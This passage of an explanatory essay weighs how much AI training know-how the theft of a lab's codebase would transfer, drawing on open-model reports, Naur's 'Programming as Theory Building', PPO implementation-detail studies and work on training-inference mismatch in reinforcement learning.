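# Codebases and Internal Tooling as Stores of AI Know-How, and What Their Theft Would Transfer

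## What an AI lab's codebase contains and what a thief could do with it

A codebase is all the source code that an organisation keeps for a particular purpose, along with its configuration files, tests and history of changes. An AI developer's codebase covers every stage of making a model, from collecting text to checking the finished product. Engineers who work out how to do part of that job well usually write a program that does it, so the software contains much of the developer's practical skill and is worth stealing. It is harder to say how much of that skill a thief would gain from the files, and the answer affects what developers should guard most closely.

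### From web text to a tested model

Leading AI companies keep their code private, so the clearest view of such a codebase comes from labs that publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, did so for its Olmo 3 language models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the software used at every stage. A large language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve the predictions. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. The team trained and tested it in about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, using a recipe it had already worked out on smaller models.

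The work starts with a data pipeline, the software that collects, filters, deduplicates and mixes training data. Olmo's pipeline took in 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules against spam, stray symbols and languages other than English cut that to about 38.8 billion, and removing copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. The idea of removing duplicates is widely known, but the code also contains specific settings, such as the minimum length at which a repeated passage is cut (500 bytes) and the most times a good page may recur in the final mix (seven, a limit the team found by experiment). The team also used experiments to set the proportions of the mix. They trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of sources, and used their scores to predict a good blend for the large model.

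A training framework then splits the model across many chips and runs the training. Olmo's framework, OLMo-core, reached roughly 41% of the chips' theoretical peak performance on the 32-billion-parameter model, partly thanks to custom kernels, which are small programs written for a particular chip that each carry out one heavy calculation. This sort of engineering can make training much faster. When the team moved a later training stage to OLMo-core from another of its own programs, the stage ran eight times as fast.

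In 2026 the institute rebuilt the framework for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, report configurations of up to 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 chips. Their kernels write each token straight into the memory of the chip that holds the right sub-network, which saves a repacking step. They also found that communicating and computing at the same time could slow the calculations by more than the overlap saved, so they left out two schemes for doing it. A finished codebase may contain no trace of such a failure, and a thief who noticed the missing overlap might well think it an obvious improvement and work for a month to add it.

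The skill is harder to locate in cluster orchestration, the software that assigns jobs to thousands of chips and recovers from failures. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the AI company Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small model, on 384 chips for nearly a month. Soon after training began, the shared storage system started dropping parts of the 24-terabyte dataset, and training stalled whenever it had to fetch them back. The engineers copied the data onto every machine's own disks. Loading the data onto a replacement for a failed machine then took an hour and a half, so they kept a spare with the data already loaded. A thief who copied the source code would probably miss this arrangement, because it consisted of a reservation in the job scheduler and staff who knew what the spare was for.

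At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it with further training, including reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. An RL environment is a task with its tools and starting state, and a grader is the code or model that scores the attempt. Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 100,000 prompts, with a different grader for each kind of task. In mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer; in programming, the grader runs tests on the model's code; and in open-ended chat, a second language model scores the response. Whoever writes a grader has to decide what counts as a good answer, and the code records those decisions in full.

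The last program is the evaluation harness, which runs tests on a model and records the scores. The skill is largely in knowing which tests to trust. The Olmo team grouped its tests using 23,000 scores from 70 outside models and removed some that were too noisy to guide decisions. For all these programs, a lab also keeps configuration files, which list the settings for a given run, and experiment logs, which record how the run went.

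Other open releases contain much the same parts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists a training framework, a data inventory, a post-training framework and evaluation harnesses, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has a similar list for a model that runs on AMD's chips. The private stacks are surely bigger, but they have to do the same jobs, and they may overlap with the public ones more than their owners' secrecy suggests. The Apertus framework is a fork (a modified copy) of Megatron-LM, a public framework of about 269,000 lines. According to Hugging Face, the company Thinking Machines Lab built its internal training library as a fork of TorchTitan, a public framework of about 9,000 lines. A thief could steal a quarter of a million lines of code that were mostly public already, and only the differences from the nearest public version would have any value.

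### What a setting records, and what it leaves out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The SmolLM3 engineers relied on it after they swapped in a new data loader, the component that feeds text to the chips. The loss (the running measure of the model's prediction error) looked a little noisy, which reminded them of a shuffling fault they had chased a few years earlier. They checked and found the same fault, then fixed it by reshuffling the data. Anyone with the files could copy that fix, but not the engineers' ability to recognize the fault from a noisy curve.

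A configuration setting falls somewhere in between. Marin, an open lab with ties to Stanford, trained a 32-billion-parameter model whose loss kept jumping through the first 80,000 steps, or about 2.7 trillion tokens. Its engineers tightened the limits on how far a single update could move the model and skipped updates that looked like outliers, with little effect. They also tried a restart and a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights). QK-Norm, which rescales certain numbers inside the model's attention mechanism before the model compares them, finally worked. Marin's public model card lists the architecture as "Qwen3-style 32B with QK-Norm attention". The same fact would take about one line in a configuration file.

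Whoever copies that line gets the stability for nothing. But the line carries no reason, and a thief who later wants to change the model has no way to tell whether the setting is holding the run together or is left over from some forgotten test. (Marin, being an open lab, lists its failed phases further down the card. A private configuration file need have no such list.)

Some settings reflect a decision about the product as well as a measurement, and nobody could tell this from the file. Following published advice, Hugging Face began its trials with 25% program code in SmolLM3's training mix, saw scores on English tests fall, and went down to 10%. Even then, the English scores were no better than with no code, but the company kept the 10% because it wanted a model that could program. Arriving at figures like this takes a lot of computing. The company ran over 100 trials, which together with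 debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

Some files do record the reasons for a lab's choices. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* pairs settings with conclusions, such as that a stabilising term "seems not harmful. We'll use it." That reason is thin, but a newcomer can learn from it that the setting matters little. A thief who takes the experiment logs along with the code therefore gets noticeably more than one who takes the code alone, whether or not the computer scientist Peter Naur was right that a program dies once the team that understood it breaks up.

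### The forms in which know-how can leave

A piece of know-how can leave a lab in a paper, internal notes, code, model weights or the memory of someone who changes jobs, and each form omits something different. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that one training recipe may exist in several of these forms at once.

A paper gives the idea and the result, usually without the false starts. Hugging Face complains that published reports "only show what worked". Internal notes cover more of the reasons and dead ends, but only those their writers thought worth recording. Code contains few of the reasons, but it contains every choice, because a program will not run until somebody has settled every detail, including the ones too dull to mention in a paper.

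Stealing a model's weights is different from stealing its code. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher at the think tank RAND, explains that a thief who has the weights avoids paying for the computing, data collection and algorithmic work, which together cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the model afterwards cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens at 2024 prices. But the weights are the output of the development process, so they let a thief use or fine-tune that model and are of limited help in making the next one.

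A person who moves to another lab brings tacit knowledge, such as the reasons behind the code, what has failed before, and how to read a noisy training curve. Nobody remembers 100,000 lines of code, and people forget exact numbers, but a person can answer questions about new situations. Code and person together are worth more than either alone, so cases where both left at the same time are hard to interpret.

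### Four uses and the net saving

A thief can run stolen code unchanged, adapt it to a different setting, add new functions to it, or learn from it by reading it.

Running the code takes the least understanding but the closest match in equipment. A deduplication tool in an ordinary programming language will work on almost any machine. But Tao and colleagues built and measured their kernels on machines with eight Nvidia B300 chips each, so a thief with other chips would have to rewrite many of the kernels.

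Adapting code to different chips can be easy for people who know the code. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that when Marin switched to an older generation of Google's chips in the middle of its training run, a slight change to how the software saved memory was enough. But these engineers knew the software and were moving between two generations of one maker's chips. People who don't know the code and are moving it to less similar chips should expect more difficulty.

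Extending stolen code is the use most hampered by not knowing why the code was written as it was, because the thief has to know which parts are safe to change. The Apertus team extended Megatron-LM, a framework written by others, to support training on more than text, but Megatron-LM has public documentation and a large community of users to ask.

A thief can learn from stolen code without getting it to run. About a trillion tokens into training SmolLM3, Hugging Face noticed that the model was doing worse than an older, smaller one had at the same point. Each copy of the model was spread over two chips, and a fault in the framework made both chips draw their random starting numbers from the same seed. Hugging Face fixed the fault with a few lines of code and restarted the run. An engineer with an entirely different framework could read those lines and check for the same mistake in an afternoon.

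What a theft is worth to the thief comes down to a subtraction:

net saving = cost of building the thing oneself − cost of making the stolen copy work

Both terms can be measured in money or time, and neither includes what the victim spent. A framework that took five years to write saves a thief very little if a free one is nearly as good, because the free one lowers the first term. The second term covers the work of turning the files into a system that does the job, including replacing links to the victim's internal services, rewriting kernels, and finding out which settings matter. AI coding tools lower both terms (Tao and colleagues used such tools on their own codebase and kernels), and it is not obvious which falls faster.

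In a hypothetical example, two firms steal the same training framework. Firm A has the same chips as the victim and engineers who have trained large models before. Firm B has different chips and already uses a public framework that it could bring up to the same standard in eight months.

| Invented example, in months | Without the theft | With the stolen copy | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A adapts the code | 15 | 3 | 12 |
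| Firm B adapts the code | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Firm B only reads the code | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Firm A gains a year. Firm B gains nothing by adapting the code, because rewriting it for other chips would take the firm as long as improving its own codebase. But if Firm B spends two weeks reading the code and learns enough settings and fixes to finish its own work in six months, it comes out six weeks ahead.

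Even Firm A's twelve months may overstate the code's value. Suppose the victim had also published a paper that, on its own, would have cut Firm A's building time from 15 months to 10. The code would then have saved only seven months more than the paper, because Firm A could have saved the other five by reading it. The comparison that matters for deciding what to protect is between what code transfers and what papers or notes transfer, and it has to be made separately for different thieves and for each of the four uses.

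## The theoretical argument that code loses value without its authors

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the best-known argument that a program loses much of its value without its authors. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) holds that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that code and documents are by-products. If he is right, someone who steals an AI lab's codebase can run the software but cannot develop it properly.

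### From programming to the death of a program

Naur calls the programmers' understanding a "theory", a word he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of an activity, in this sense, if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know what each part of the code corresponds to in the outside world and why it takes the form it does. They can also work out how to change the program when the world changes. The SmolLM3 engineers who recognized a shuffling fault from a noisy curve drew on something like this understanding.

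Naur next argues that nobody can put the whole theory into rules or documents. To change a program well, a programmer has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur thinks people cannot state the criteria for such a resemblance, any more than they can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. Similarly, a student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have the theory of Newtonian mechanics until they can see that a pendulum and a planet are both cases of it. Naur also borrows Ryle's argument that applying rules well is itself a skill. If that skill consisted of more rules, people would need further rules for applying those, and so on without end.

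Naur then argues that programmers need the theory to modify a program intelligently. They can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right output. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches stuck on the side, and only someone who has the theory can tell which is which. As people without the theory add more patches, the program decays.

In Naur's view, a program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team must rebuild the theory, which Naur calls "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* (2012) quotes him as still maintaining, in 2011, that program development is about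 building an understanding, not creating text.

### The compiler that group B took over

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good compiler for one language and computer. Group B needed one for a slightly larger version of that language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group A supplied the annotated code, full documentation, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

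Group B sent its plans for the additions to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had proposed patches to the compiler that would have "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity", instead of using facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With their help, group B got the compiler it wanted.

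Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler, without group A to advise them. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made that structure entirely ineffective.

A thief would normally have nobody to review their plans, and so would be worse off than group B. Naur says little about that situation because he thought people with no knowledge of the original team's theory would hardly ever be given a dead program, but theft gives them one.

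Still, the story is weaker evidence for the death of programs than it looks. Group A, whose own design was at stake, judged what counted as damage. Nobody gave the same job to a team that started from scratch, so we can't tell whether group B would have done better without the old code. After about ten years, programmers were still modifying the compiler, so somebody evidently found it worth keeping even though it was dead or close to it by Naur's definition.

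His other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The maker's fault-finding programmers had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any extra documentation that would help them. Programmers who operated individual installations had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

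Neither example includes a measurement. Naur complains in the same essay that nobody had properly tested the popular programming methods, partly because controlled experiments cost so much, and his own view hadn't been properly tested either. His argument gives a good reason to expect a gap between what a program's authors can do with it and what strangers can do, but it doesn't show whether strangers would need two weeks or two years to close that gap. The value of stolen code depends mostly on how long that would take.

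### Where the premises are weak

The weakest step in the argument is from "no set of rules is enough" to "only contact with the authors will do". Ryle's regress argument shows that every text needs a reader who already has some skill, but that reader could have learned the skill anywhere. Ryle himself thought that theories could be passed on in writing. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he describes having a theory as being prepared "either to tell it or to apply it", and says that an intelligent pupil who receives the lesson comes to have the theory too. He adds that telling is only one use of a theory. Someone who has mastered Euclid can solve new problems as well as cite the theorems. So Naur can fairly reply that reading about a program is not the same as mastering it. But in that case the reader lacks practice, which a thief can get by working with a stolen copy for as long as he or she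 likes.

Naur's example of recognizing faces is also weaker now. Nobody wrote down adequate rules for recognizing a face, but software learned to do it from examples. A skill that people can't write down as rules therefore isn't necessarily limited to people, and only tests can show how far coding agents can pick up the theory of unfamiliar code.

Another objection is that programmers could write down their reasons but mostly don't bother. Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, blame a kind of myopia. People write the documents near the end of a project, when they have lived with the major decisions for so long that they take them for granted, so they record the small details they are afraid of forgetting. Parnas and Clements recommend writing each design document before the code and consulting it throughout. They also record every alternative they rejected, with the reason.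 One of their examples, a requirements document for a military aircraft's software, was still guiding tests and changes many years after the software went into service.

Naur's compiler case partly answers this, since the documentation did discuss the facilities that group B overlooked. The blogger codepoetics argues in *Holding A Theory* that group B had the answer but didn't know which part of the documents mattered, and that better documents could have shown the newcomers the easy ways to extend the compiler. That seems right for extensions the authors foresaw. For other extensions, Naur's point about building flexibility into programs also applies to documents. Preparing for each possible change costs money, and whether the preparation is useful depends entirely on future events.

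Tests and design records preserve reasons too. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, recommends decision records that state what a team chose, why, and what it rejected. She warns that teams need to capture this when they decide, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, goes further and claims the opposite of Naur. He argues that a coding agent starts each session with no memory of the last one, so any theory of the program has to be stored elsewhere, mainly in the code. In the records of Monperrus's own agents, 28% of the lines they saved belonged to edits containing some value that the agent had first seen by running a program. A thief who copied that code would get many facts that the agents had to run programs to learn. But Monperrus counted facts that reached the code and did not test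 whether a stranger could extend it. He also accepts that nobody can execute a goal or a reason, and that running a program does not check its comments.

Another limit of tests is that those checking only output will pass a bad change if it gives the same output as a good one. Group B's patches, for example, would presumably have produced a working compiler.

The most important objection for theft is that a thief doesn't need the authors' theory, only one that is good enough. Wyssusek (2007), in *A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "programming as Theory Building"*, points out that teams bring different backgrounds to a program and so are unlikely to rebuild identical theories. Naur concedes this. Soon after calling revival "strictly impossible", he describes it as "at best costly" and says the new theory may differ from the old one and conflict with the code in places.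 He therefore rules out recovering the original theory but leaves room for a workable substitute, though building one would be expensive. Some evidence suggests that readers don't build one spontaneously. *Reusing processes and documenting processes* describes experiments in which programmers documenting someone else's program mostly described the text in front of them and did not question why the author had chosen that solution. However, their task was only to document the program, and they might have asked why if they had needed to extend it.

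Naur thinks the new team should discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he expects would cost no more and perhaps less. The net saving from theft would then be zero or negative. But that holds only if the cost lies in designing and writing the program. Much of the cost of AI training code lies in experiments, such as Hugging Face's trials for SmolLM3. A thief could rewrite all the code and still keep the settings found through those experiments.

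Naur assumes that a program's authors have a theory of it to lose. Storey describes a student team that got stuck in week eight of a project because simple changes kept breaking things, and nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, argues that nobody may ever have had a theory of AI-generated code. Engineers who once understood a system can also approve generated changes until they understand only an older version. Having an agent rewrite the code doesn't help, because the new team skips the work that would have taught them the program. Ginac offers a framework and has run no study, but *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources, reports a similar growing gap between what software does and what its developers understand. Owners who don't understand their own code have less of an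 advantage over someone who steals it.

The people who wrote the code may still have some private help in reading it. O'Brien (2026), in *Who is scientific code for?*, observes that scientists who work with agents are inventing their own conventions for marking which parts of a codebase people should read, without writing them down. A thief would copy the marks without knowing what they meant.

### What the argument implies for each use

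Naur's argument applies least to running stolen code unchanged, since he says that dead programs can go on producing useful results. But his example of a monitoring system suggests that even this can be difficult. The system's operators had trouble without changing the design, and a thief who runs someone else's cluster software for a month will also encounter faults.

Adapting stolen code to a new chip is a kind of modification, so Naur's argument should apply, but the thief can check the result against the original. If a rewritten kernel gives the same numbers on the new chip as the original gave on the old one, it is correct, whether or not anyone understands the design. Group B moved its compiler to a different computer, and all the trouble Naur reports came from the additions to the language. That he reports none from the move is only weak evidence that such adaptation is possible without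 understanding the design.

A thief has no test for whether stolen code has been extended well. Suppose a thief wants a stolen training framework to handle a new type of model. The thief's engineers find several places where the new code could go, and the model trains properly with any of them. The choice will determine how hard the next three additions are, but only the victim's employees could say which place is best.

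Naur's essay, if anything, supports the idea that a thief could learn from reading stolen code. Naur thinks the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on familiarity with model solutions to typical problems, and a leading lab's codebase contains many of them. The thief can fit these solutions into their own theory without having to recover the lab's.

### Code that ages quickly, and thieves who know the field

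Group B's compiler deteriorated over about ten years, but AI training code may be out of date within months. A thief who wants one good model can patch the stolen framework carelessly, finish the training run and discard the code before the patches cause problems. But a thief who wants to keep up with the victim has to extend the code repeatedly as chips and model designs change, and so runs into the problem Naur described almost at once.

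Short-lived code also leaves less time to learn it. An expert on the nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos said that they took years to learn, and it makes no sense to spend that long on a framework that will be obsolete next year. Short-lived code is probably also less well documented. *Generating Software for Well-Understood Domains* (2023) argues that owners who expect to keep software for 20 years or more should also expect key staff to leave, and that documentation can then be worth as much as the code. A lab that expects to rewrite its framework soon has little reason to document it for strangers.

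A rival lab is far better placed than a newcomer to use a stolen codebase. Much of what Naur calls theory concerns the world outside the program, which for a training framework means how large models behave in training and how clusters fail. The rival's engineers already know this and lack only an understanding of how this particular codebase deals with it. That gap can still cause trouble, as it did for group B, whose members presumably knew about compilers. But a rival lab will usually have its own framework, built on its own theory, and can copy useful settings and fixes into it without adopting the rest.

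Hiring one of the code's authors would help either thief, though perhaps by less than Naur's compiler case suggests, because Group B could consult a whole team. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), which draws on interviews about research software, concludes that people with different kinds of expertise develop the theory together through source code and lists of issues. A single recruit would bring only one person's share of it. The newcomer would need much more of the theory than the rival, because it has no framework of its own and would have to extend the stolen one.

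## Experiments on small implementation details that change training results

Code doesn't capture the understanding Naur described, but it does contain details that papers leave out. Researchers have measured how much some of these details affect results by training a model twice, changing only a few lines of code that the paper omits or mentions in passing, and comparing the two runs. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, where such lines can determine whether a model keeps improving or collapses halfway through training.

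### Nine additions to PPO

The best-known case involves two algorithms by John Schulman and colleagues, TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization, 2015) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017). Both train a policy, the network that chooses an agent's actions. The agent acts for a while, then the software makes the actions that went better than expected more probable and the others less probable. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it went than expected. The data come from the policy before the update, so they are reliable only for policies close to it, and too large an update can ruin the agent.

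TRPO limits each update with a constraint. It picks the new policy with the highest expected advantage, provided that the KL divergence between the old and new policies (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) stays below a fixed limit. That takes a costly calculation at every step. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead. If r is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, PPO maximises the average of

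min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before brings no further gain. Researchers generally thought PPO the better algorithm and credited the clipping.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's public PPO code and found nine additions, which they called "code-level optimizations", that the paper barely described or left out. The code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescales the agent's observations, cuts off extreme values of both, sets the network's starting weights by a special scheme, and sometimes lowers the learning rate (the size of the updates) during training. It also limits how fast the network's predictions of future reward can change, caps the size of each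 gradient, and uses a particular activation function. None of these additions is specific to PPO, so the team could add most of them to TRPO and also remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each score, on tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move.

In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020), Tomar, Shani and colleagues ran a similar comparison while testing their own algorithm. They used five of the additions together with GAE, a published method for estimating advantages, and averaged five runs for each score. The table gives both teams' results on the three tasks they share.

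| Task | Study | PPO, bare | PPO with additions | TRPO, bare | TRPO with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Engstrom and colleagues | 2,735 | 3,292 | 2,791 | 3,050 |
| Walker2d | Tomar and colleagues | 424 | 1,490 | 2,454 | 4,473 |
| Hopper | Engstrom and colleagues | 2,142 | 2,513 | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| Hopper | Tomar and colleagues | 1,281 | 2,051 | 2,382 | 1,979 |
| Humanoid | Engstrom and colleagues | 674 | 806 | 586 | 1,030 |
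| Humanoid | Tomar and colleagues | 448 | 529 | 449 | 4,414 |

The two teams agree that the additions matter and that clipping doesn't explain PPO's success. Engstrom and colleagues tested a version of PPO with a tuned set of additions but no clipping, and it still beat PPO without the additions on all three tasks.

They disagree about how much the choice of algorithm matters. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that it matters less than the additions do. On Walker2d the largest difference the additions made was 557 points, against 242 for the algorithm. But this compares the largest effect of each kind, and the average case is less clear. On Humanoid the additions gave PPO only 132 points, while TRPO with additions beat PPO with additions by 224. Tomar and colleagues report that TRPO was consistently ahead, with or without the additions, and on Walker2d their bare TRPO beat PPO with everything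 added. (Hopper is an exception. PPO with additions came out slightly ahead there, well within the margin of error.)

Both teams took PPO's additions from the same public code, but one scored 3,292 on Walker2d and the other 1,490. Engstrom and colleagues searched for good learning rates and clipping limits, whereas Tomar and colleagues used the settings in the original paper. Tomar and colleagues also trained for ten million steps, although on some tasks PPO had started to get worse after about one million. The teams also meant different things by "bare", since the first team's bare versions already included GAE. So a list of tricks may transfer only part of a result, with much of the rest depending on the settings used with them.

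The TRPO result is the most useful part of this work for the question of theft. Engstrom and colleagues read a PPO program, moved its details into TRPO without help from its developers, and raised the Humanoid score from 586 to 1,030. A thief who only reads stolen code would hope to do the same. Finding out which details mattered was the compute-intensive part. The team trained agents with all 16 combinations of four of the details, but did not have enough compute to do the same for all nine. They also thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first version of PPO and TRPO.

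### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Developers of language models now have a similar problem that is harder to see. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and learning from them, and most developers use a different program for each. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers quickly. A second program, the trainer, recalculates the probability of every token in those answers and updates the weights. The two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities, even though they load the same weights. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

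Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which a program adds the numbers. Models commonly store their numbers in BF16, a compact format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. A program that adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gets 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 each time. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258. Real programs usually do their sums in FP32, a more precise format, so the errors are far smaller, but they arise in the same way.

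The order of addition depends on how a kernel divides its work, which can change with the number of answers a chip is processing at once. The inference engine and the trainer also use different kernels. The engine may merge several operations into one kernel and keep the intermediate result in FP32 until the end, while the trainer runs the operations separately and rounds to BF16 after each. The BF16 numbers they return can therefore differ.

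These differences then pass through every layer of the model. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can send a token to another sub-network, after which the calculations diverge much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Most of the tokens had nearly identical probabilities in both programs, but where the inference engine produced "that", the trainer's most likely token was a colon and a line break, with a probability of about 56%.

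For a single token, the mismatch ratio is

k = p / q

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and q is the inference engine's. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so small differences compound. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports that unmodified vLLM in BF16 differed from the trainer by an average of 0.0008 nats per token. A nat is a unit on the natural logarithm scale, and this average corresponds to a typical k of about 0.9992.

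| Length of answer | Typical ratio for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.9992 |
| 100 tokens | 0.92 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.45 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.0017 |

For a typical answer of 8,000 tokens, a length that is not unusual for a model that reasons at length, the trainer assigns about one six-hundredth of the probability that the inference engine did. That average is what remains after differences in opposite directions cancel out. The figure comes from distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's judgement of its answers, but the reinforcement learning measurements below are similar.

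An average also hides the largest gaps on individual tokens. *ScaleRLT* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times, reports a gap as large as 1.6 nats in 4,096-token answers with BF16 weights, meaning that one program gave the token about five times the probability the other did. With FP32 weights the gaps were about a thousandth as large, but FP32 takes twice the memory.

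### What the mismatch does to training

Policy gradient methods assume that the model being updated produced the answers. If the answers came from a different distribution, each update is slightly wrong. To find out whether these errors add up, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's model code and kernels and always adds numbers in the same order. Its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The team then ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM.

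The larger experiment used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 64 H100 chips. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. Since the runs differed only in the inference engine, differences in rounding and the order of addition were enough to ruin the training.

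A second experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, a method derived from PPO that scores each answer against others to the same question. The formula for r uses the old policy's probability, which either program can supply. When the trainer supplied it, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. When vLLM supplied it, the reward sank to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. The published formula does not specify which program to use, so two engineers could both implement it correctly and get different failures.

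Removing every difference between the inference engine and the trainer is a lot of work and may be unnecessary. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) first varied whether each program merged operations into larger kernels ("compiled") or ran them one by one ("eager"). They tried all four pairings on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training was stable when both programs used the same mode and collapsed when they used different ones.

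The team then found three places in the model where merging changes where rounding happens, and changed the trainer to round where vLLM does. They tested this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. All four collapsed with the default software, and none did after the change. Changing only the path that encodes each token's position was also enough to prevent collapse, and it added at most about 2% to the trainer's computing time.

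Before the change, the average mismatch on the three models they measured was between 0.0004 and 0.0007 nats per token. Correcting the position path lowered it by just 22%, 9% and 3%, but all three models stopped collapsing. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in different places affect the updates differently, which would explain this, though they haven't shown it. They also found that making one of the other two places more precise, on its own, increased the mismatch on two of the three models. Their experiments cover one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems, so the position path may not be the weak point elsewhere.

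If agreement between the trainer and the inference engine matters more than the precision of either, then part of the know-how is in the combination. A thief who runs a lab's trainer with another inference engine, or with a later version of the same one, could lose that agreement without getting an error message. The first sign might be a collapse several hundred steps into a training run.

### Comparing the corrections

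Other teams leave the mismatch in place and correct for it in the learning rule. The textbook method, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio k. This is correct on average, but a few tokens with very large ratios can dominate the update, so most methods in use cap those ratios or discard the tokens.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a new correction method with eight existing ones and with no correction. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems, three times for each method, and tested them on five sets of problems. The new method caps k at 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the trainer gives a token, so the cap is 1.23 when p is 0.9 and 3.07 when p is 0.1. The first model scored 31.0% with the smallest gain in precision,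 a switch from BF16 to a finer 16-bit format, which was the same as its score with no correction. It scored 34.8% with the new method and 34.2% with the best of the existing ones.

The new method had the highest average on all three models, although its lead over the runner-up was sometimes within the variation between runs. The ranking of the older methods differed from model to model. GSPO, for example, was the worst on the first model, where it did no better than the untrained model, and the second best on the third.

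The numbers inside the corrections mattered as much as the choice of method. With a fixed cap of 2, the first model averaged 31.4%. With a fixed cap of 1.13, which affects about as many tokens as the team's own method, it averaged 8.9%. The team's method also uses a safeguard of 0.005 to keep the cap from tightening too far on tokens the model is nearly certain of. Without it, the average fell from 34.8% to 29.0%. Someone could explain the idea of capping the ratio in a sentence but would probably leave out a value like 0.005, which a copied configuration file would include. In this case, the value is also printed in the paper.

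But a copied correction may not suit the thief's system. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates two sources of mismatch, the arithmetic described above and stale weights. Stale weights occur because many developers save time by letting the inference engine keep generating with old weights while the trainer produces newer ones. The researchers trained a small model on number puzzles for 40 steps and compared corrections under each source of mismatch. Without any mismatch, the model solved 46.5% of the test puzzles.

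| Correction | Low-precision arithmetic | Stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both together | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the part of the update that the mismatch would cause regardless of the rewards. It recovered all the performance lost to low-precision arithmetic but did poorly with stale weights. In the low-precision runs, the mismatch added up to 8.9 nats over a long answer, a factor of about 7,000, and training with score centering still went well. So the size of a mismatch doesn't reliably predict the harm it does. The runs were short and the test had only 64 puzzles, but the gap between the columns is large. A thief who copied score centering from a lab that keeps its weights synchronized would get poor results in a system that doesn't, even if the code was correct.

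### Details that outsiders find

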